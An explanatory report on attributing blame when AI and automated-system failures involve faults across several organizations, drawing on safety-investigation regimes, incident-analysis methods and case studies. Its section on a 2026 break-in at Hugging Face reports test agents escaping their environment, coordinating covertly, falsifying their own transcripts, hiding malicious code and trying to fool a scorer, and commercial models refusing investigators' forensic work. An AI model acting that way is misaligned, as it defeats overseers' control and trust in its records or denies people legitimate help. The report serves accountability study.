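# Attributing blame when AI failures arise from interacting faults across organizations

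## Who investigates, and what each inquiry is for

Attributing blame for an AI failure means working out which acts, omissions and conditions caused the harm, who was behind them, and what each person or organization should answer for. This is fairly simple when only one thing broke, but many failures combine several faults. For example, an automated system makes an error, the screen doesn't show the error, a person trusts the screen, and some of the data came from another organization.

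Three kinds of organization recur in such cases. The developer (called the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act) builds the AI model or automated system. The integrator builds a developer's model into a product with its own data feeds and interface. The deployer, such as a hospital or an army, uses the system in its own work. One company can fill all three roles, as Uber did when it tested its own self-driving system on public roads. Data suppliers and regulators fit none of these roles but also appear in the findings.

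Some of the best-documented cases involve no AI in today's sense. The Patriot missile system's classifier, which mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles in 2003, and the flight software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 followed fixed rules that engineers had written and used no machine learning. The inquiries are still informative about AI because the investigators had to deal with an automated judgment based on bad or missing inputs, operators who had very little time to check it, and equipment and decisions from several organizations. Their analysis of the machine itself is less applicable, because an engineer can read a fixed rule and explain exactly why it fired but can seldom do the same for a trained model. An inquiry into an AI failure will therefore often be less sure of the machine's part.

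### Three questions inside one

"Who is to blame?" combines the questions of what happened, what should change, and who should pay or be punished. The answers can point to different organizations. The company that can make the cheapest repair may have broken no law, and a new rule may not make the person who clearly broke an existing one any more attentive.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, treated the first two questions separately after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the inattentive operator first among the causes and addresses its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of vehicle administrators. The NTSB took no position on the third question.

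Different bodies investigate these questions, and they require different amounts of proof. The standards below for regulators and courts are the usual American ones.

| Body | Main question | Standard of proof | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigator | What happened, and what should change? | No courtroom threshold | Causes, contributing factors, recommendations |
| Air Force accident board | What happened? | More likely than not | Public report with an opinion on cause |
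| Regulator | What must change? | Usually more likely than not | Orders, recalls, fines |
| Civil court | Who should pay? | More likely than not | Judgment, often for damages |
| Criminal court | Who deserves punishment? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Verdict and sentence |
| Company's own review | What should we change? | Whatever the company chooses | Internal findings and fixes |

### Safety investigators

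A safety investigation is an inquiry held to prevent a repeat, under rules that keep it from deciding fault or liability. The international model is Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), makes prevention the "sole objective". It requires each state to set up an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulators and to keep the investigation separate from any proceedings over blame. Independence matters because a regulator's own conduct can be among the causes. In the Uber case, the NTSB listed weak oversight by Arizona's transport department as a factor.

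ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. A contributing factor is an act, omission or condition without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe, so the term includes factors that made the outcome worse without causing the accident. Under both definitions, identifying a cause or factor does not imply fault or liability. ICAO also asks investigators to determine causes only "if possible", so an inquiry can properly end without finding one.

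Investigators depend on people who talk freely, and the rules in ICAO's Annex 13 are meant to protect that openness. A state may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or the investigators' own analysis for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. A witness therefore cannot be certain of this protection. From November 26, 2026, the 2024 edition also covers certain remotely piloted aircraft, for which the evidence includes the remote pilot's station and the data link as well as the aircraft.

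Keeping safety investigations separate from blame is harder in practice than on paper. In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that some states had terminated safety investigations or handed them over entirely to other organizations, sometimes without a final report. In response, its Council amended the annex, with guidance that a state with a conflict of interest may delegate the inquiry to another state or invite outside observers. Both steps are optional, and the amendment applies only from November 2028. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common cause of delay in final air accident reports.

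The NTSB works on the same principle across aviation, highways, railroads and pipelines. Under the procedural rules that the NTSB revised in 2017, its investigations have "no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Its powers are nonetheless considerable:

- Investigators can subpoena witnesses and evidence, including personal electronic devices, and can copy relevant records whatever their date.
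- They can enter the accident site and take possession of wreckage, and the agency alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.
- The agency's inquiry has priority over those of other federal agencies, except where officials suspect a crime.

The NTSB also lets interested organizations take part in its investigations. It can designate a manufacturer or operator as a party if that organization can supply technical staff, but it excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Including these organizations creates a conflict of interest, because the people who know a product best usually work for the company that made it. To manage this, the agency can expel a party that withholds information, and a party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must hand over the findings. Few outsiders who investigate an AI failure have similar powers.

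An NTSB investigation produces a report that first names one or more causes, which the agency calls probable causes, followed by contributing factors, findings and recommendations. The NTSB's rules on the nature of its investigations do not tie "probable cause" to a courtroom standard of proof. The agency can recommend changes but cannot order them.

Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages over that accident. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines the report containing the agency's determinations separately from the factual report, which litigants may use. A party that relies on the wrong document can have it excluded. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge excluded an NTSB report and the parts of an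 expert's declaration that drew on it, despite the other side's argument that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible.

Not every country has the American ban. The legal scholar Jason Chuah observes that a court or tribunal could take judicial notice of a published safety report, accepting it without formal proof, though special considerations may apply when someone offers it to prove fault. A company that cooperates with safety investigators in several countries therefore can't assume that every court will exclude their conclusions.

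### Two Air Force inquiries into one accident

The US Air Force investigates serious aircraft accidents twice to deal with the conflict between candor and accountability. A safety board looks for ways to prevent future accidents, and a separate accident board prepares a public report.

The safety board's work is privileged. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), the service may not use privileged material to discipline anyone or to determine liability. Investigators may promise confidentiality to a reluctant witness, or to a contractor that designed, built or maintained the equipment, and may do so in friendly-fire cases. They may not offer it routinely, and a witness who lies loses the protection for the whole statement.

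The accident board's job is nearly the opposite of the safety board's. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) lists preserving evidence for litigation, claims and discipline among its purposes. Commanders also brief the families of the dead in person on the accident board's report. The safety board passes on all its non-privileged facts, but not its confidential interviews or its reasoning, and an expert who advised the safety board may not advise the accident board. The safety board therefore has the most complete account but cannot publish it, and the accident board must build its public account from the remaining evidence. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether the safety board reached the same conclusions.

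The U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations* requires an opinion on the cause of an accident whenever the evidence is sufficient. The opinion is the board president's alone, and the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Civil and criminal courts may not consider the opinion as evidence.

Under the U.S. Air Force's but-for test, a fault is a cause if the mishap would not have happened without it. A "substantially contributing factor" played an important role, but correcting it alone would not have prevented the mishap. This is narrower than ICAO's contributing factor, which needs only to have made the accident more likely or more severe. Two inquiries can agree on every fact and still classify the same fault differently.

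Little's *KC-46A aircraft accident investigation report released* describes a refueling accident in July 2025, in which the boom of a KC-46A tanker became stuck in an F-22 fighter, struck the tanker's tail and fell into the Atlantic. The president of the investigation board found one cause, the control inputs of the tanker's boom operator, and one substantially contributing factor, the F-22 pilot's failure to account for the KC-46A's "stiff boom characteristics." The stiffness is a property of the equipment, but it appears in this summary of the finding only as something the pilot should have allowed for.

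The Air Force requires each cause and each factor to pass the more-likely-than-not test separately, but sets no such test for the combination. Suppose a board finds four faults, each 60 percent likely, on independent evidence. Each fault passes the test, yet the chance that all four were present is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. Real evidence is rarely independent, so the true figure will usually be higher, but an account built from individually proven faults can still be doubtful as a whole. This matters more when an accident involves more organizations.

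The Air Force convenes its boards case by case, from within the service. Britain's Ministry of Defence instead has a standing body, the Defence Accident Investigation Branch. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations* describes the branch's investigations as independent and "no-blame." Like the Air Force's boards, the branch is part of the defense establishment, so it is closer to the organizations it investigates than a civil investigator would be.

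### Regulators, courts and companies

Regulators can order changes that safety investigators can only recommend. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, can ground an aircraft type or order a repair. Its staff take part in the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation investigations, but the board does not let other agencies take part in deciding the probable cause. A regulator needs enough evidence to justify its order, but it can often act to remove a danger before anyone has established all the causes.

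In a civil case, the injured person chooses whom to sue, and the judge or jury decides whether those defendants are liable and how to divide the damages among them, under rules that vary by jurisdiction. An organization that contributed to the accident may barely figure in the result if nobody sues it. Prosecutors also choose whom to charge, but they must meet a much higher standard of proof. An acquittal is therefore weak evidence about causes, because a jury that thinks a fault probably led to a death may still have to acquit.

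A company's own review is often the first inquiry and may be the only one. Its staff have access to the logs, the design documents and the people who made the decisions. But their employer has reasons to prefer some answers over others, and they have no power to investigate other companies. Such a review can cover the company's own faults very well while leaving out almost everything about the other organizations involved.

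### An invented example

A made-up hospital case illustrates these difficulties. A three-year-old girl weighs 33 pounds, or about 15 kilograms. Company A runs the records system, which sends her weight with the wrong unit, as 33 kilograms. Company B developed an AI model that proposes drug doses. The model accepts the weight, though it is implausible for a three-year-old. For a drug dosed at 10 milligrams per kilogram, the model proposes 330 milligrams instead of the correct 150, and attaches a low-confidence warning.

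Company C, the integrator, sells the product that contains the model, and the product's interface hides the warning. A pharmacist at Hospital D, the deployer, routinely approves doses without reading warnings and approves this one. The child receives more than twice the correct dose.

After the model proposed the dose, catching the error required both a visible warning and a pharmacist who reads warnings. This pharmacist would have approved the dose even if Company C had displayed the warning, and a more careful pharmacist would have had no warning to read. Either fault alone was enough to let the error through, so correcting only one would have changed nothing. This is called overdetermination. Under the Air Force's definitions, neither the hidden warning nor the unread screen would be a cause, and each could at most be a substantially contributing factor. Company C and Hospital D could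 both truthfully say that better conduct on their part would not have saved the child from the overdose.

The NTSB's mandate is transport, so it would not investigate. Hospital D would probably conduct the first inquiry. Its records would show who approved the dose but might not show that a warning had ever existed.

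## Gathering evidence that several organizations hold

In the hospital example, Hospital D has the approval record, Company C has the code that hid the warning, Company B has the model's full output, and Company A has the message with the wrong unit. Someone has to put all of this on one timeline, and each company has reasons to share some records readily and delay others. Company B, for example, would gladly prove that its model attached a warning but would be less eager to show how often the model accepts implausible weights.

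An investigator who can't compel disclosure gets only what the companies choose to release. When an organization investigates itself, outsiders may wait a long time before it releases anything. By late November 2026, for example, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into that year's strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### The party system

The NTSB brings the interested organizations into its investigations as parties. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees cover roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and another 500 in other modes of transport, so the agency has little choice but to borrow experts from companies.

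By law, the Federal Aviation Administration is a party to every aviation investigation. The NTSB chooses the other parties from organizations whose employees, activities or products played a part in the accident. Under the NTSB's party form, participation is a privilege that "confers no rights or benefits."

The parties' engineers take part in the fact-finding. The regulation on parties, which FindLaw reproduces, lets the NTSB share one party's proprietary information with the others, though the agency must keep that information confidential as far as possible. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also lets parties propose findings based on their own reading of the evidence.

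There are good reasons for the party system to exclude lawyers and the representatives of claimants and insurers. A lawyer's duty is to the client's case, and engineers would probably speak less freely with one in the room. Litigants would also get early access to evidence they would otherwise have to obtain through the courts. But the system also excludes victims and their families. *Who Gets to Talk*, a Lawline course for lawyers, observes that they may have the greatest interest in knowing what went wrong.

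This adds to a broader criticism that companies shape the findings. A manufacturer's engineers help the NTSB's staff interpret test results, while nobody present represents the people who died. The manufacturer can benefit without lying, by quickly providing data about the pilot's mistakes and never mentioning a design memo that nobody knows to ask for.

Parties to an accident investigation help find facts but do not decide causes. According to NTSB guidance (2024), the board's five members vote on the probable cause and on any changes to the staff's draft report. Rival parties can also check one another, because an airline has good reason to challenge an interpretation that suits the manufacturer. This check is weaker for AI. Airlines and engine makers employ people who can read flight data, but an AI developer may be the only organization that knows how its model was trained, in which case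 no other party can correct it.

### What to preserve when an AI system is involved

Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. Many AI products have nothing comparable, and ordinary operations can destroy the evidence, for example when a developer retires a model or a logging system deletes old entries on schedule. Somebody has to stop this within days, often before anyone knows which records will matter. In the hospital example, these are the ones to save:

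| Record | Likely holder | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Company B | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| Prompts and other inputs | Companies B and C | What information the model had |
| Data from partners, exactly as received | Companies A and C | Where the wrong unit came from |
| Tool calls and their results | Company C | Whether the software looked up the child's age or earlier weights |
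| Model's full output | Companies B and C | Whether there was a warning |
| What the screen displayed | Company C and Hospital D | Whether the pharmacist could have seen the warning |
| Who approved the dose, and when | Hospital D | Whether there was time for a real check |

The screen display is probably the easiest of these to lose. A log of the model's output doesn't establish what the pharmacist saw, because the display also depended on the interface version and the hospital's settings. If nobody saved an image of the screen, investigators need a working copy of the old interface to recreate it.

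Investigators need both the sender's and the receiver's copies of partner data. If both contain "33 kilograms", the error arose at Company A or earlier. If Company A's copy has "33 pounds", something changed the unit on the way. Rerunning the model and getting a correct dose wouldn't prove that the first dose was correct, because many AI models can give different answers to the same prompt.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, connect records like these to possible causes. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. Their framework borrows from the human-factors methods of aviation and divides causes into three classes:

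- **System factors** come from development and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use: an ambiguous task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with hidden instructions that hijack the agent.
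- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors bring them about.

To test these possibilities, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases seldom contain the more sensitive material, such as a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it generates before acting). Companies report to these databases voluntarily, though new reporting duties may change what they must disclose.

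One of the paper's examples shows why logs alone are not enough. In April 2025, OpenAI updated a model and found that it had begun to flatter users. The company suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem only in combination. An outsider with logs of every conversation could have documented the flattery but could not have found that explanation.

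The framework is about agents, and none of its three classes clearly covers the pharmacist who approves doses without reading. An investigator would need a second method for the people and organizations around the system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a review of the field, describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent."

### Finding the faulty step automatically

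Some products divide a task among several AI agents, which can produce a log too long for a person to read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the fault instead. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer realistic questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, a mature system with five specialized agents.

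For each failure, three experts had to agree on one responsible agent and one decisive step. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts didn't always agree on which mistake was the most serious.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using language models to find the error in the logs. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it reported a mistake, or was repeatedly asked which half contained the error. The best scores were 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. On the human-designed system, the best score for the step was under 9 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

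Those scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, such as OpenAI's o1, so they tell us little about what current models can do. The benchmark's definition of a decisive error is a more lasting problem. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps proceed correctly, would have turned failure into success. This resembles the Air Force's but-for test, but when several errors qualify, the benchmark counts only the earliest. In the hospital example, that would be Company A's wrong unit, so a model could score 100 percent on such cases without mentioning the hidden warning or the pharmacist. Counting only the earliest error may suit a programmer deciding where to start debugging, but it is a poor way to assign responsibility among four organizations.

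### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

Hugging Face had the first usable evidence. By July 16, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had more than 17,000 recorded events and had concluded that an autonomous agent system was behind them, but it didn't know which model. The commercial models it first asked to examine the attack refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model it could run on its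 own computers.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident, starting from different evidence. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't yet know that they mattered. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the attack, and had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

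Some of the best evidence about the attack belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The reconstruction relied on logs the agents had left in a third party's computing environment, which they were using as a base. Hugging Face recovered these logs while fighting the intrusion and matched them with records from its own platform.

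The start of the timeline depends on who draws it up. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on July 9. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11, presumably because the earlier actions happened elsewhere. But OpenAI traces the unauthorized message board, which the agents used to exchange requests and information, back to May. A timeline that starts on July 9 covers the attack fairly completely but omits every warning that OpenAI missed.

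### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. As described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received:

- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought
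- more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board
- interviews with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000

METR's access improved because it kept asking. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, though some duplicated the first set. METR then chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that it had a record of slightly over 90 percent of that activity.

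The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

METR established from this material that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. An internal research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, for about 5 percent.

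METR also revised the account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face knew in detail what the agents had done, and had inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. But the best evidence of their motive was in their chains of thought, which OpenAI held. These mainly suggested that the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. Agents had learned to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts. All of them looked like small tests, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. It also couldn't rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI collected its copy on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board.

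Another weakness of METR's analysis is its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the reading to the model. It missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR found no proof that the model had lied to it, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. These problems are better evidence than the Who&When scores of how well a 2026 model analyzes a real incident, although METR had no answer key and could not calculate an accuracy rate.

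OpenAI also controlled what METR could ask. The two organizations agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior during dates that OpenAI had chosen. The questions didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its own investigation was sound. METR also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, METR had excellent activity logs but very little access to the system, so it could say much more about the agents' reasoning than about the system factors behind it.

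One of the seven questions, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed, was included at OpenAI's request. METR found that it probably had. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, and an impossible task encourages an agent to look for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable, but it concerned a test that other people had created, while questions about OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope. The criticism of the NTSB's party system, that companies shape findings, applies more strongly here because OpenAI could set the investigation's scope, which a party to an NTSB investigation can't do.

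OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future and that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones.

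### What each organization said of its own part

OpenAI made admissions that a cautious lawyer might have advised against, and California sued it over the break-in that November. On June 27, its staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and to the agents' message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. It said the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put these missed signals in its headline. OpenAI said more mildly that "with the benefit of hindsight," some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It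 also stressed that the models had been running without the safeguards in its commercial products.

Hugging Face acknowledged that the attackers had used two weaknesses in how it processed datasets, which it had since fixed. The attackers had spread through its internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face had also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

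The compromised server at OpenAI ran Artifactory, a program made by the software company JFrog. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports that JFrog credited OpenAI's models with discovering nine previously unknown flaws in self-hosted versions of the program, and said it had fixed them all. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) uses the episode to argue for rapid repairs. That argument is fair but incomplete, because the flaws were in JFrog's product before OpenAI's agents found them.

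The agents used a computing environment on Modal, a cloud service, as their base. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that an unnamed customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform. OpenAI's account agrees. Bubna's statement implies that the customer was at fault.

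## Mapping the faults in each organization

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed faults at OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog and a customer of Modal. To explain how such faults arose and combined, investigators usually start from the last error before the harm and work backward to the decisions that made it possible. People in other departments or companies made many of those decisions long before the error.

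Dekker (2017) contrasts an old view of human error, which treats an error as the conclusion of an investigation, with a new view, which treats it as the starting point. Investigators who take the new view go on to ask how the error was connected to people's tools, tasks and working conditions. In the hospital example, an investigation based on the old view would end with the pharmacist who approved the dose without reading. Investigators taking the new view would also ask how many doses the pharmacist had to approve in an hour, and whether earlier warnings had been worth reading.

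The old view survives partly because it is comforting. Reason (1997) observed that familiar reactions, such as retraining whoever made the error or writing another procedure, relieve anxiety because people see someone acting, even if the next accident is just as likely.

### Three methods

James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Harm gets through when the holes line up. An investigator who uses this model of layered defenses works in four steps:

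1. List the safeguards that should have stopped the harm.
2. Find the hole in each one.
3. Sort the holes into active failures (errors by people close to the harm) and latent conditions (weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators had left in place earlier).
4. Trace each latent condition to the decision that created it.

In the hospital example, the pharmacist's approval is an active failure. The hidden warning is a latent condition, because Company C had built it into the interface before the child needed the drug. The model is easy to explain, but it treats the safeguards as separate slices. A pharmacist who rarely sees a warning may stop looking for one, and the model has no obvious place for this effect of one safeguard on another.

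The AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen devised in the 1990s, is better at showing influences. It is a diagram with about six levels, which from bottom to top are equipment and surroundings, physical events and people's actions, operational management, company management, regulators, and government. The investigator places each event or decision at its level and draws an arrow to whatever it affected, then looks for whatever shaped each entry from a higher level and adds that too. If a regulator had approved Company C's product without looking at the screen, the approval would go near the top, with an arrow down to the hidden warning. The diagram fits all four organizations on one page. However, an arrow can mean anything from "caused" to "made slightly more likely," so a crowded AcciMap can make a trivial influence look as important as a decisive one.

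Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, organization or device that directs a process, and it needs an accurate model of that process to do so safely. A thermostat's model may include only the current and target temperatures, while a pilot's includes other aircraft in the sky. Accidents often happen when the model is wrong, even if every component works as designed. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the descent engines because it wrongly registered that the spacecraft had landed.

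A CAST analysis begins by naming the hazard and the rules that were supposed to prevent it. The investigator then draws the control structure, which shows who could direct whom and what information came back. Starting with the equipment and moving up, the investigator asks four questions about each controller:

- What was it responsible for?
- What did it do, or fail to do?
- What did it believe about the situation?
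- Why did that make sense to it at the time?

The last two questions need adjusting for software, which has data and rules instead of beliefs and reasons. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the assumptions about causes behind older safety tools are no longer complete, because computers and people's roles have changed so much. She is promoting her own methods, but others use them too. In 2025, for example, a master's student at MIT used CAST to study destructive behavior among sailors during an aircraft carrier's overhaul.

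### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft were part of Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. An AWACS, a radar plane that tracks and directs other aircraft, was monitoring the area.

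The lead pilot twice reported a radar contact to the AWACS. The first reply was "clean there," meaning the controller had nothing on his screen at that position. About three minutes later the reply was "hits there," from which the pilots could tell that something was there but not whether it was friendly. They flew past for a look and fired. The encounter lasted about seven minutes.

The table applies the four CAST questions to the people closest to the event. It draws on *Engineering a Safer World* and *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

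| Controller | Responsibility | What they did | What they believed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 lead pilot | Identify aircraft before firing; report unknown ones | Made one pass, called the helicopters Hinds and fired | No friendly aircraft had entered yet, because the day's schedule had him going in first |
| F-15 wingman | Confirm the identification | Answered "Tally two" and fired when told to | They were Hinds, because his leader had said so |
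| AWACS en route controller | Control aircraft on their way to and from the zone | Kept the helicopters instead of handing them over, then dropped their symbol from the screen | They were near the edge of the zone, where they usually flew |
| AWACS controller for the zone | Warn and direct aircraft inside it | Did not mention the helicopters | He had never spoken to them, because nobody had handed them over |
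| Airborne command officer | Represent the air commander aboard the AWACS | Did not intervene | The pilots would ask before firing, because that was the procedure |
| Black Hawk pilots | Use the zone's radio frequency and identification code | Kept the settings for outside the zone | The AWACS was tracking them, and nobody had told them the settings were wrong |

The last column is the least reliable because most of it comes from people at risk of prosecution. The lead pilot's account on the day of the shootdown differed from his testimony nine days later, and the wingman changed his account of whether he could identify the helicopters as Hinds.

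Some of the explanations don't depend on anyone's honesty. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three to four seconds while flying at more than 500 miles an hour. When the Air Force re-created the pass, the test pilots couldn't identify the Black Hawks or see any of their American flags. Fighter pilots had trained with photographs the Army had taken from the ground, none of which showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks that made it look like a Hind. The map should also include whoever chose those photographs, though much further from the harm.

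A map of the faults should also include the AWACS screens. When the helicopters' signal faded behind mountains, a surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to mark their last known position. The senior director didn't acknowledge the arrow, and the system deleted it after 60 seconds. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the accident investigation never analyzed the design of the displays.

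### The identification codes

The aircraft also carried an electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which one aircraft sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft answers with a code. The Black Hawks were using the code meant for use outside the zone. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that this was why the F-15s got no answer to one type of query.

GAO found this conclusion wrong. On two of the attempts the lead pilot described, his equipment should have displayed a response whatever code the helicopters used, and the AWACS was receiving their signals during the same period. The pilots also tried a second, encrypted type of query, which brought a momentary friendly response and then nothing. Neither the board nor GAO could establish why. Using the wrong code departed from procedure, but the evidence that it contributed to the deaths is weak.

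### The planning that kept the helicopters apart

Higher up, the Army and the Air Force had planned their flights almost separately. The daily air tasking order had only "as required" for the helicopters' times, and the flowsheet that fighter pilots carried on their knees omitted them. A rule barred aircraft from entering the zone before fighters had searched it. Headquarters had exempted the helicopters but hadn't told the fighter pilots.

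The radios were also incompatible. The F-15s used jam-resistant radios and could switch to an ordinary mode for certain friendly aircraft, but the Black Hawks weren't among them. Even on the right frequency, the helicopter crews couldn't have heard the fighters. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that an investigator assigning blame could therefore ignore the wrong frequency, but one trying to prevent another accident has to fix both problems.

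The task force's operations plan dated from 1991. The mission changed that year, and a person key to communication between the two services left, but nobody took over his duties. The accident board found no evidence that anyone had updated the plan by 1994.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook called the underlying process "practical drift." People adapt written procedures to fit their daily work, and each change seems sensible where it is made. Problems arise when units whose practices have diverged suddenly need to coordinate, because each expects the others to follow the written rules.

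The AWACS crews provide good examples of this. Most helicopter flights went to a village just inside the zone, so controllers thought it inefficient to hand them over for a few minutes. On April 14 the helicopters flew much deeper. Their pilots reported the destination by its code name, "Lima," but the en route controller didn't know which town it meant and didn't look it up. At the later court-martial, the defense couldn't find any crew member at the AWACS home base who had ever used those code names.

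Snook also gave weight to a broken radar console, which had forced the en route controller to sit away from the zone controller. *Engineering a Safer World* disputes this, arguing that en route controllers routinely kept control of the helicopters even when they sat beside the zone controller. It adds that this en route controller didn't know where the helicopters were, so he couldn't have told his colleague. These objections are persuasive, which makes drift the better of the two explanations.

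### What the board found and whom the Air Force punished

The Air Force began a safety investigation on the day of the shootdown but dropped it in favor of an accident board, which could disclose more to the public. The board took testimony from 137 witnesses in 42 days. Its president attributed the shootdown to a chain of events that began when the task force failed to give clear guidance and ended when the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters and the wingman failed to say that he hadn't identified them himself.

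GAO largely accepted this account but found significant gaps. Besides the mistake about the codes, the board hadn't mentioned that the F-15 pilots were required to report an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command officer. The board had also repeated testimony that this officer had no authority to make decisions, although better-informed witnesses had said he could stop an engagement. A week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an airborne command officer's order to break off an intercept. The director of air operations had then told the F-15 unit's representative that the officer's word was final, but the board never learned of that directive.

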